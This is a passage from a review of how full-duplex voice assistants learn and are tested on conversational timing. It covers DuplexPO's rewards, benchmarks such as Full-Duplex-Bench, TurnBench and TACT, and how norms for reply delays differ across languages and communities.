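*Decoupling Conversational Dynamics* proposes DuplexPO, a method that compares the model's timing with that of a person in the same conversation. The recordings come from Fisher and from Seamless Interaction, a Meta collection in which the talk is more often question and answer. One of the two people in each recording stands in for the assistant.

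DuplexPO trains the model on short windows around the moments when one person in a recorded conversation spoke. Each window starts one second before the person began speaking and ends two seconds after they finished, unless it would run into the next window. DuplexPO takes at most three windows around full turns and one around a backchannel from each conversation. The model hears the recording up to the start of the window, then decides for itself every 80 milliseconds whether to speak until the window ends.

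The reward has four parts, and each applies only where it is relevant:

- **Starting a turn.** The model earns up to 1 for starting when the person did.
- **Backchannels.** It earns 1 if it makes a sound during the person's "mhm", and less the further away its sound falls.
- **Yielding.** It loses up to 1 for talking on after the user barges in, once a short allowance has run out.
- **Bad habits.** It loses up to 1 for such things as missing its turn, speaking when nothing called for it, or letting a backchannel grow into a speech.

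The formula for starting a turn is

reward = exp(−*τ*² / 2*σ*²)

where *τ* is the number of seconds between the model's start and the person's, and *σ* sets how tolerant the formula is. With an illustrative *σ* of 0.5 seconds, late replies earn the following:

| Model starts | Reward |
|---|---|
| With the person | 1.00 |
| 0.25 s later | 0.88 |
| 0.5 s later | 0.61 |
| 1 s later | 0.14 |

DuplexPO penalises early starts more heavily than late ones. If *σ* were 0.25 seconds for early starts, starting a quarter of a second early would incur the same penalty as starting half a second late.

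The model makes four attempts at each window, and training compares their rewards. For example, attempts that start 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds late receive rewards of 0.88, 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01, which average 0.41. DuplexPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.3, 0.6, −0.8 and −1.1. Training then makes the choices in the first two attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely. If all four attempts receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that window. A further penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, so it retains what it has learned about answering questions.

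DuplexPO did better than Moshi, PersonaPlex and two versions of its own model trained without the rewards. One version had only ordinary fine-tuning, and the other was also trained to imitate the natural conversations.

| | Moshi | PersonaPlex | Ordinary fine-tuning | With imitation | DuplexPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fisher** | | | | | |
| Average error in start time | 1.99 s | 1.50 s | 0.98 s | 1.14 s | 0.69 s |
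| Ended full turns on time | 76.5% | 80.3% | 92.1% | 78.9% | 98.7% |
| Ended backchannels on time | 66.7% | 69.2% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 100% |
| **Seamless** | | | | | |
| Average error in start time | 2.16 s | 1.77 s | 1.22 s | 1.34 s | 1.03 s |
| Ended full turns on time | 69.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 63.0% | 93.6% |
| Ended backchannels on time | 71.3% | 84.0% | 79.4% | 63.4% | 93.3% |
| **Full-Duplex-Bench v3** | | | | | |
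| Delay before replying | 0.44 s | 1.41 s | 7.33 s | 14.24 s | 0.24 s |
| Started while the user was talking | 12% | 15% | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| Gave up the floor before the user resumed | 71.9% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 93.3% | 100% |

The last two columns are the most useful comparison, because both models learned from the same conversations. DuplexPO, which was trained with rewards, learned much better timing from them than the ordinary version did. It also did slightly better on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so improving its timing didn't make its answers worse.

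The paper concludes that DuplexPO can tell a finished turn from a hesitation. Its interruption figure is weak evidence for this because it excludes every case in which the model began to speak during a user's pause, and those cases matter most to Marta at the cupboard. The last row suggests that the model stops speaking before the user resumes. That is better than talking over her, but she may still have heard an answer to half a request.

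The paper also says that better scores mean a better experience for users, but the judge was Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, which read transcripts with timestamps. Excluding ties, it chose DuplexPO over the ordinary version in 77% of the Fisher conversations and 69% of the Seamless ones. To check that Gemini was sensitive to timing, the researchers shifted one speaker's turns a second earlier or later without changing the words. Gemini picked the original over the early version in 21 of 26 conversations and over the late version in 18 of 26, though the second result could be chance. People may well judge early starts the same way, but the researchers did not ask them.

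In another of the paper's experiments, a reward based on a neural network's estimate of the state of the conversation helped less than the formula, probably because the estimate was too coarse to show whether a particular start or stop was right. In a further experiment, learning from only the best and worst of the four attempts at each window cut the share of Seamless turns that ended on time from 93.6% to 77.8%.

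### Whose timing is the target?

DuplexPO's formula sets its zero point at the moment when one particular person spoke. If a caller took 1.5 seconds because she was looking for a pen, 1.5 seconds counts as the right answer for that window. Such accidents largely cancel out over thousands of windows, but the callers' shared habits do not, so the model learns the pace of American strangers on the telephone as though it were correct.

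Stivers and colleagues' averages show how the formula would score replies timed to another community's norms. On average, a Danish reply comes 0.46 seconds later than a Japanese one. With *σ* at 0.5 seconds, a model that replied at the Danish average would score about 0.65 against a Japanese reference. A Japanese-paced reply would be early against a Danish reference, so the stricter *σ* of 0.25 seconds would apply and the reply would score only 0.18. Replies after the four-second silences that Gardner and Mushin recorded would score close to zero against either reference.

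Current models are too inaccurate for this to be the main problem. DuplexPO's average error is 0.69 seconds on Fisher and 1.03 seconds on Seamless, both larger than the difference in reply timing between Danish and Japanese. Some of that error is unavoidable, since the person could have spoken a little sooner or later. But a model with errors this large on individual replies can match a community's tempo only on average, if at all.

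The windows surround moments when somebody spoke, so the model gets little practice with long silences. It could learn from these recordings how soon to answer a question, but hardly that two people on a porch can be content to say nothing. ASPIRin went further and discarded any clip in which speech filled less than half the time. That is a sensible way to remove dead recordings, but it would also remove most of a recording of a quiet evening together.

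The paper acknowledges much of this, noting that its rewards may miss culture-specific timing and that the moment a person chose is not the only right one. It suggests evaluation in more languages and with individual users as a remedy. That would reveal the problem, but fixing it requires different training targets.

### Learning from users' conversations

Conversations between people can't reveal the mistakes a machine makes. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) let many people talk to Moshi about anything they liked, then turned its mistakes into training examples.

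Each example is a preference pair, which consists of the conversation so far, Moshi's poor reply and a better one. A language model, Mistral Large 2, flagged places in the transcripts where Moshi's reply was unhelpful, wrong or unsafe, where it talked over the user, or where Moshi failed to reply. Because language models are unreliable with timestamps, a program also checked the timing. If Moshi had cut the user off, the better reply usually had the same words but began after the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral Large 2 wrote an answer and placed it after the question.

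Training then makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Wu and colleagues calculated these probabilities from Moshi's text stream alone, because including the sound made training unstable. This still teaches timing, since the padding in the text stream shows when Moshi is silent.

The mixture of training examples was a norm choice, because the frequency of each fault in users' conversations could not determine how many examples of each to use. In the 57% of pairs where only the timing was wrong, Moshi had failed to answer in 82% of cases (about 72,000) and had cut the user off in 18% (about 16,000). A model trained on all of these pairs would learn mainly to speak up. The final set kept about the same number of interruptions but only some 9,000 silences, so it taught the model to hold back more often than to speak up.

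The training raised accuracy on three question-answering tests by an average of 3.1% and results on two safety tests by 6.9%. People who talked to the new version also found it more coherent, engaging and relevant. These are mostly improvements in what Moshi says, so they are only indirect evidence that preference pairs improve timing.

Describing the method as alignment "from user interactions" also overstates the users' role. They supplied the conversations, but Mistral's model and a program determined what counted as a mistake, and nobody asked users whether the interruptions had bothered them.

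To protect privacy, Wu and colleagues deleted the users' voices and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts, keeping every word at its original time. This preserves the pauses but loses much of what a listener would use to interpret them. For example, when someone who stutters gets stuck in the middle of a word, the synthesised version may contain only silence. The team also removed transcripts with recurring recognition errors, such as strings of meaningless letters. This could easily have excluded people who repeat sounds when they stutter, though the paper doesn't report whether it did.

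### A judge that listens

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, trained a model to evaluate conversations from their audio. The model writes one analysis of the content and another of the timing, then gives a single score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise.

A judge that follows the words has an advantage over a formula because it can take context into account. For example, whether "mhm" is a backchannel or an answer depends on what came before it. The judge can also recognise that an assistant stopped correctly for an interruption but then forgot what the user had said.

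The judge was trained mostly on 6,361 synthetic conversations, about 40% of them with a planted fault, plus 100 recordings of people talking to each other and 289 of people talking to assistants. It was right 98.5% of the time on new, similar synthetic conversations. On real conversations with assistants, it was right in 34 of 44 cases, compared with 30 for GPT-4o and 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its lead over GPT-4o could be luck. A version trained without the real recordings was right in only 25. Synthetic faults are evidently much easier to detect than real ones.

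The judge's standards came from a small group too. Seven fluent English speakers collected the conversations with assistants, deliberately provoking both good and bad behaviour. The synthetic "delayed" replies came after two to five seconds, and the judge's instructions list a pause of more than three seconds between speakers as an example of a harmful pause. By that standard, the friends in Templeton and colleagues' study would have failed for silences they enjoyed, and so would an assistant that stayed quiet for four seconds after Marta told it about her aunt.

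Chen and colleagues have not yet used the judge to train a speech model. Its single mark would be a handicap in training, because it doesn't show whether a model failed on its words or its timing. The researchers suggest giving separate rewards for words and timing. That would also let a developer replace the timing standard without changing the content standard.

### Does timing learned in one language work in another?

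The most direct evidence concerns a turn-taking predictor rather than a full-duplex model. In *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection*, Inoue, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained separate versions of the VAP model on English, Mandarin and Japanese, with 92.5 hours of conversation for each, and another version on all three. They tested whether the models could predict who would speak after a shared silence, a task where guessing would score 50%.

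| Trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Mandarin | Tested on Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.6% | 68.6% | 59.4% |
| Mandarin | 65.3% | 84.5% | 59.7% |
| Japanese | 64.5% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| All three | 77.2% | 84.6% | 76.5% |

Each model did better than chance in the other languages, so some of the cues carry over, but it did much worse than in the language it was trained on. One difference between the languages seems to be the role of pitch. Flattening the pitch of the voices lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points in Mandarin and Japanese but did not lower it in English.

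The table probably overstates how much language matters. The English and Mandarin recordings were telephone conversations, while the Japanese ones were video consultations with a travel agent. In the English test, the same speaker carried on after about 90% of the silences, compared with 57% in the Japanese test. A model moved between the English and Japanese data therefore has to handle a different kind of conversation as well as a different language. An English model might have done better on English travel consultations than on Japanese ones, but the study can't show this.

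The bottom row is more encouraging. One model handled all three languages about as well as the specialist models did, though it had three times as much training data. With a small addition, it could also identify the language almost perfectly. So a single model can apparently learn several sets of timing habits and use the right one, as long as it can detect from the speech which applies. Identifying the language is enough to pick out a Japanese speaker, but not to determine whether an English speaker grew up with Tannen's New Yorkers or her Californians.

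### What culturally varied training would need

A model would first need recordings of conversation, which are expensive. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) adapted Moshi to Japanese, and the final stage of training alone used 344 hours of dialogue with each speaker on a separate channel. *MultiTalk* (2026) used 54,400 hours of English and Chinese. No comparable set of recordings exists for Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language.

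The recordings would also have to be comparable. If the Japanese data come from travel agents and the American data from strangers chatting, the model will learn travel agents' timing as the norm for all Japanese speakers. Recording each community doing the same few things, such as planning a meal, asking a favour and sitting together with nothing to do, would be more useful than collecting a larger set of whatever is available. Recordings of people sitting together would also supply the silences that present methods skip.

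The reward should accept a range of timings instead of treating one person's timing as the only right answer. A developer could play people from a community the same exchange with different delays and use the share who find each delay acceptable as the reward. In a hypothetical example, 90% might accept an answer to a question about dough after half a second, and 60% after two seconds. If the user had just shared news of a death, 20% might accept a reply after half a second, and 85% after two seconds. The best delay could then depend on what the user said, and the ratings would measure what people want from an assistant.

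Most listeners would probably prefer the faster reply, because few people stutter. Developers would need to give extra weight to the answers of people whom assistants often cut off, or train the model to behave differently when it detects that someone needs more time.

Even good data about a community would give only a starting point, because people within it differ so much. *Reference-Guided Turn-Taking Style Transfer for Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models* (2026) tries to steer Moshi and two related models towards one speaker's turn-taking habits, measured from a five-minute recording, which is far too little to train a model on.

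## How can an assistant's timing be tested?

Most tests of timing play recorded speech to an assistant and check whether it speaks, stops or stays silent when the test's designers think it should. These tests catch plain faults well, such as answering while the speaker is mid-sentence. They reveal less about whether listeners would find the timing acceptable, because most are run without asking any listeners.

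### Full-Duplex-Bench

Full-Duplex-Bench began in 2025 with four tests, in which the assistant hears somebody pause mid-turn, talk at length when only a backchannel would be welcome, finish a turn, or interrupt. Soltani and Boulianne explain in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) that a backchannel doesn't count towards the take-over rate.

*An LLM Is All You Need* compares recent scores, including those of a model that its developers at the company AveraLabs built:

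| Take-over rate when the user | Clips | Better | Moshi | PersonaPlex | AveraLabs | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses (synthetic speech) | 137 | Low | 98.5% | 58.4% | 17.0% | 1.0% |
| Pauses (real conversation) | 216 | Low | 98.0% | 66.2% | 26.7% | 12.0% |
| Talks at length | 55 | Low | 100% | 32.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Finishes | 119 | High | 94.1% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Interrupts | 200 | High | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
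| *Delay after the user finishes* | | Short | 0.27 s | 0.07 s | 0.44 s | 1.47 s |

GPT-Realtime rarely speaks at the wrong moment but takes about a second and a half to reply, while PersonaPlex replies almost at once but speaks in most pauses.

The benchmark also counts backchannels and rates a higher count as better. AveraLabs' model produced one about every 14 seconds, while GPT-Realtime produced one about every 140 seconds. That standard may suit English speakers, but Mandarin listeners use far fewer backchannels.

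The same model's score can change from one laboratory to another. Soltani and Boulianne ran PersonaPlex on the English pause clips and got a take-over rate of 30%, whereas the published rates average about 63%. Their result for another model, Freeze-Omni, was close to the published one (53% against 54%), so the difference may come from how each team set up PersonaPlex.

Version 1.5 tests overlapping speech, using the same four kinds of voice that Marta's assistant may hear in her kitchen. The assistant should respond to an interruption and keep talking through the other three.

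| | Better | Moshi | Freeze-Omni | AveraLabs | Gemini Live | GPT-4o Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to an interruption | High | 50% | 72% | 42% | 33% | 78% |
| Resumes after a backchannel | High | 6% | 80% | 24% | 93% | 70% |
| Responds to a side conversation | Low | 20% | 58% | 8% | 0% | 91% |
| Responds to background speech | Low | 21% | 63% | 6% | 70% | 93% |

GPT-4o Realtime, an older OpenAI model, would have let speech from a radio take over the conversation. Gemini Live ignored every side conversation but responded to only a third of real interruptions. In May 2026, Thinking Machines reported an average score of 77.8 on this version for its own model, compared with 39.0 to 54.3 for other companies' models in six settings.

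Version 3 uses recordings of people who hesitate and correct themselves while making requests that require software tools. If somebody says "book it for six, no, seven", an assistant that acts at "six" comes in too early and gets the time wrong. Thinking Machines' model, helped by its background model, completed 68% of these tasks at the first attempt, and the other models completed 48 to 58%. The benchmark also measures how often each model interrupts, because a model can complete a task despite bad timing.

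### TurnBench

*TurnBench*, which the voice company Sesame and its partners released in August 2026, contains 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors. The 106 actors spoke in six styles, including arguing, teaching and telling a story. Three annotators labelled each stretch of speech.

A system has to detect two kinds of event. An *end of turn* is when the speaker finishes and the other person takes over, and an *interruption* is when the listener takes over before the speaker has finished. It is a false alarm to report an end of turn when the speaker has only paused, or an interruption when the listener has only said "mhm". A detection counts as correct if it comes between a quarter of a second before the event and three seconds after it.

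The test covered 14 systems, four of which show the range:

| | Ends of turns found | False alarms | Median delay | Interruptions found | False alarms | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Activity Projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s | 94.5% | 10.7% | 0.99 s |
| OpenAI, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s | 99.0% | 45.8% | 0.18 s |
| OpenAI, silence and meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s | 48.4% | 27.1% | 0.20 s |
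| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s | not tested | | |

Among systems that kept false alarms under 15%, Voice Activity Projection, which forecasts who will speak in the next two seconds, detected the most events of both kinds. It was still slower than people. With interruptions excluded, the actors typically began their turns 0.15 seconds before the other person had finished. Every system tested this way made false interruptions more often in casual chat than in arguments, because friends produce so many backchannels when they chat.

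TurnBench keeps an event only if at least two annotators gave it the same label and similar start and end times, which removes about 14% of events. Annotators mostly agreed about when the removed sounds happened but not about whether the speaker was taking the floor. Tannen's New Yorkers and Californians would probably have disagreed about the same sounds. Dropping them makes the scores cleaner but also removes many of the moments where norms differ. The release includes each annotator's labels, so researchers could study the disagreements.

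### How a slow connection can improve a score

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, tested seven systems, including GPT-Live, on 221 items. (The team works at AveraLabs, whose own model was not among the seven.) Five of the thirteen scenarios measure conversational timing:

- **Pause.** The user stops for 1.5 seconds mid-sentence, and the assistant must not start speaking during the silence.
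- **End of turn.** The assistant must start between 0.05 seconds before and 2.5 seconds after the end of the user's last word.
- **Listening.** During a long story, the assistant must give at least one short acknowledgement and say nothing longer.
- **User backchannel.** Sounds such as "mhm" must not derail the assistant's answer.
- **Interruption.** The assistant must respond to the user's new request.

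| Passed | Pause | End of turn | Listening | User backchannel | Interruption | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 77% | 97% | 60% | 97% | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini Live | 46% | 96% | 50% | 83% | 100% | 77% |
| GPT-Realtime | 87% | 93% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| PersonaPlex | 75% | 18% | 83% | 77% | 93% | 68% |
| Moshi | 29% | 4% | 78% | 70% | 36% | 41% |

Much of GPT-Live's lead comes from a delay of about 1.5 seconds between the model and the listener. When He and colleagues removed the delay by using the server's clock, GPT-Live's overall score fell from 86% to 56%. By that clock, it spoke in 28 of the 30 pauses and began answering before the user had finished in 21 of the 30 end-of-turn items. Because of the delay, most of these early answers had reached the listener after the user finished speaking.

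The pause test may also be too lenient. If GPT-Live starts a reply half a second into the pause, the user hears it half a second after she resumes speaking. The reply talks over her, but it passes because she didn't hear it begin during the pause.

The delay doesn't seem to be specific to this experiment. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured about 1.4 seconds of delay in the network and OpenAI's service, and the connection method that ChatGPT uses in a browser did not shorten it. The 86% is therefore closer to what a user hears, while the 56% is closer to how well the model judges turns. If OpenAI sped up the connection without changing the model, GPT-Live would probably interrupt more.

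He and colleagues call their time limits "normative choices". Letting replies start up to 0.3 seconds early, as people often do, changed only Moshi's score. The listening rule matters more, because an assistant that listens in silence fails it. GPT-Realtime passed only 10% of the listening items but took the floor in 5%. OpenAI's sample prompts include a fractions tutor that should listen mostly in silence, and it could fail for the same reason.

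In another scenario, the assistant must correct the user's grammar as soon as it hears a mistake. The correction must start within 0.3 seconds of the wrong word, and no system managed this. A human teacher would probably fail too, since people need about 0.6 seconds to plan a single word. But the systems still failed when He and colleagues allowed one second. When they accepted any correction that began while the user was still talking, GPT-Live passed two of the ten items, Freeze-Omni passed one, and the rest passed none.

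### When the user sets the time

Thinking Machines built two tests in which the user specifies when the assistant should speak. In TimeSpeak, the assistant must speak at set times, as with the company's breathing reminders. In CueSpeak, it must respond to spoken cues while the user is still talking. A language model marks each response, which earns credit only if both its content and its timing are right.

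The company also adapted three tests that use video:

- The assistant counts repetitions of an exercise aloud, and its count near the end must be within one of the true number.
- It stays quiet until the video answers a question, then gives the answer. Complete silence scores 25 out of 100, and wrong answers lose marks.
- It says "start" and "stop" as somebody begins and ends an action, and the score depends on how well that interval matches the real one.

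With these tests, developers mostly don't have to decide whose norm to use, because the user has chosen the moment. They still have to decide how late is too late, and half a second matters more for a breathing exercise than for an oven reminder. A model could also pass all five tests and still answer Marta too quickly when she talks about her aunt.

### Scoring by what the speaker wants

In September 2026, Shamsaie and Modarressi argued that the right timing depends on what the speaker is trying to do, so neither silence nor overlap is a failure in itself. Their benchmark, TACT, has 9,728 episodes, mostly from recorded English conversations. At least three annotators read the context of each episode, saw how the other person had responded, and chose one of six intents. They also judged whether silence would be acceptable.

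| What the speaker is doing | Share of episodes | Silence acceptable | Typical start of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking an answer | 31.6% | 5% | 0.4 s after the turn |
| Holding the floor | 18.2% | 90% | 3.0 s after |
| Raising something that needs thought | 16.1% | 40% | 1.9 s after |
| Inviting a backchannel or help | 15.3% | 45% | 0.2 s before the turn ends |
| Abandoning the turn | 9.6% | 50% | 2.8 s after |
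| Asking a rhetorical question | 9.2% | 85% | 2.6 s after |

The timing score compares the assistant's response with the range of human responses. In a simplified version, take the share of people who would have started replying by a given second. Subtract 1 if the assistant has started by then, or 0 if it hasn't, and square the result. The penalty is the sum of these squares:

penalty = Σ (share of people who have started − 1 or 0)²

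Suppose that after a factual question, 80% of people have started replying by one second and 95% by two, with no change up to five seconds. After a question that needs thought, the shares at one to five seconds are 10%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 60%. With these invented numbers, the penalties are:

| Assistant's response | Factual question | Needs thought |
|---|---|---|
| Starts after 0.3 s | 0.05 | 1.87 |
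| Starts after 2.5 s | 1.55 | 0.67 |
| Stays silent | 4.25 | 1.07 |

An instant reply is nearly perfect after the first question but the worst choice after the second. The real score treats time as continuous and starts two seconds before the turn ends, so that welcome overlap can earn credit. It also gives more weight to the moments when people usually reply and blends intents when annotators disagree.

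For any single episode, the formula gives the lowest penalty to an assistant that starts at the median time at which people would start. An assistant that always did this could outscore real people, because their timing varies.

No current system is close to doing that. On the full TACT benchmark, which also scores the length of replies and disruptive overlap, people averaged 0.86, compared with 0.47 for the best model (GPT-Realtime-2) and 0.18 for a program that never responded. When Shamsaie and Modarressi applied the pass-or-fail rules of Full-Duplex-Bench, Moshi came second because of its speed, but it came tenth of eleven on TACT.

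How quickly people replied depended on the speaker's intent. They replied within a second in 78% of the episodes where the speaker wanted an answer, but in only 12% of those that needed thought and 7% of those with a rhetorical question. Moshi replied that quickly at least 95% of the time. The systems were also bad at coming in early. When a speaker invited a backchannel, people began it before the end of the turn 63% of the time, compared with 14% for PersonaPlex and under 6% for the other systems.

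To check the scores, five raters judged 1,280 episodes. TACT's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. The pass-or-fail rules reached 0.46, or 0.62 when adjusted for intent, so the finer measure of time helped as well. This is good evidence that intent matters, but Shamsaie and Modarressi took their human timings from conversations in English. A community that finds silence after a question more acceptable would need a different table.

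### Tests in French and Spanish

Soltani and Boulianne built two French versions of Full-Duplex-Bench from real recordings. One uses telephone calls from 1996, mostly between Canadian friends and relatives. The other uses European French conversations about hotel bookings, in which the callers thought they were talking to a machine but a person was secretly producing its replies. The researchers also scored the people in the recordings as though they were assistants:

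| | Canadian calls | Hotel bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Took the turn in a pause | 19.3% | 4.0% |
| Took the turn when the other person had finished | 77.3% | 99.0% |
| Took the turn after an interruption | 86.0% | 92.1% |
| Relevance after an interruption (0 to 5) | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Under the benchmark's rules, the Canadian friends missed nearly a quarter of the turns they could have taken. In the hotel bookings, a simple chain of French models scored higher for relevance (3.5) than the person playing the machine. A developer who aimed for perfect scores could therefore make an assistant less like a person.

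The choice of clips also biases the test toward quick replies. For the end-of-turn test, Soltani and Boulianne used only speaker changes with a gap of less than a second and favoured the shortest gaps. Applying that rule to Garrwa conversation would exclude many of the long gaps.

They conclude that most timing measures behave similarly across languages, while relevance scores fall sharply when an English model answers French speakers. This finding is about the measures and doesn't show that the same timing suits both groups. The recordings also aren't matched. PersonaPlex took the turn in 30% of the English pauses, 45% of the Canadian ones and 23% of those in the hotel bookings, so the kind of conversation may matter more than the language.

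Popoca Moran and colleagues ran 77 simulated freight negotiations in Spanish with each of three systems and measured the delay where the caller would hear it. The median wait was 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live, 2.6 for Pipecat and 3.1 for LiveKit. The waits in Pipecat's own records were 9% too short and those in LiveKit's were 22% too short, mainly because the records left out the time the sound spent travelling. OpenAI publishes a delay of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, which matches the model's timestamps but is a third of what a caller would experience.

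Using a software tool added about a second to the wait in every system, more than the difference between any two systems. A faster tool might therefore improve the timing more than a better turn detector would. But the study used recordings of one speaker and no listener ratings, so it can't show whether a Mexican trucker would mind waiting 2.4 seconds.

### Matching a reference or satisfying a listener?

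Full-Duplex-Bench, TurnBench and InteractionBench measure how well an assistant's timing agrees with a reference, which is either what somebody did in a recording or a rule the designers wrote. The start-time errors in DuplexPO's results also measure agreement with a reference. A reference works well for clear cases, since almost nobody wants an assistant to answer after a user says "Add flour to the shopping list, and".

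In less obvious cases, agreement with the recording differs from acceptability to listeners. If the person in the recording replied after 0.2 seconds, a reply after 0.7 seconds might be just as welcome. A reply at the recorded moment could also annoy a listener who expects a machine to wait longer than a friend would. TACT comes closest to measuring acceptability, because its annotators judged silences and marked the range of times when a reply would be welcome. The experiments in which listeners rated slow answers tested acceptability more directly, but they mostly used human voices.

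Sesame acknowledges in its announcement of *TurnBench* that English timing may not suit Japanese or Danish speakers. The benchmark can't test this because it includes neither group and collects no ratings.

### What an average can hide

Suppose an assistant wrongly takes the turn in 10% of mid-turn pauses. That could mean 10% for everybody, or 5% for four fifths of speakers and 30% for the rest:

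0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 4% + 6% = 10%

If everyone pauses equally often, the smaller group gets 60% of the interruptions. In a conversation with ten pauses, treated as independent, someone in the larger group has a 40% chance of being interrupted at least once, and someone in the smaller group has a 97% chance. An assistant that interrupted everyone in 12% of pauses would rank lower, even though it would interrupt the smaller group much less often.

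A small test can't precisely measure how often an assistant interrupts a smaller group of speakers. The real-conversation pause test in Full-Duplex-Bench has 216 clips, so a group that makes up a fifth of them would have about 43. If the assistant interrupted 13 of those, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 44%. The uncertainty would be greater if a few people had supplied most of the clips.

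Many tests use too few voices to compare groups of speakers. Most InteractionBench items use one synthetic voice, and the Spanish study used one real voice. Shamsaie and Modarressi report scores by region, age and gender, which showed that the best system did worse with Indian-English speakers. A benchmark for household assistants should also report results for people who stutter, older people and second-language speakers.

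### A test across cultures

A cross-cultural test would need matched recordings, in which people in each community do the same few things, such as asking a factual question, requesting a favour and sharing bad news. The equipment should be the same throughout, and the relationship between the speakers should be similar. Speakers should use their own words, because a translated script could introduce another community's rhythm.

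The researchers would then add an assistant's reply at different times, such as 0.2 seconds before the turn ends and 0.2, 0.8, 2 and 5 seconds after. Another version would have no reply. The words and voice would stay the same. Each rater would hear only one version of an exchange, know that the second voice was an assistant, and choose "too early", "about right" or "too late". Those answers should translate more reliably than a scale for "naturalness".

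Raters would come from each community, including people whom assistants often cut off. If each person rated one clip, the researchers would need about 300 people per group to reliably detect a difference between 70% and 80% approval. Communities that share a language, such as English speakers in Delhi and Chicago, could also rate each other's recordings. That would help separate what listeners expect from how speakers talk.

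The results should stay separate for each group. Suppose raters approve of replies to a factual question as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Delay | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 90% | 60% |
| 0.8 s | 75% | 85% |
| 2 s | 30% | 65% |

One assistant replies after 0.2 seconds four times out of five and after two seconds the rest of the time. Its expected approval is 78% in community A and 61% in B. Another always replies after 0.8 seconds, with expected approval of 75% in A and 85% in B. The second has the higher average approval, but people in A would slightly prefer the first.

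Raters who only listen can't show how people change their behaviour to cope with an assistant, as Emma did when she stopped saying "oui". Some participants should therefore also talk to the assistants and afterwards mark the moments when they felt rushed, ignored or interrupted.

None of the benchmarks described here does all this. The French tests include two communities but no raters, and their conversations don't match. TACT has raters, but its timing data come from English. M3-DuplexBench, listed by He and colleagues, covers several languages but uses synthetic user speech. The closest precedent is the 2011 experiment by Roberts, Margutti and Takano with American, Italian and Japanese listeners, but those listeners judged people, not an assistant.
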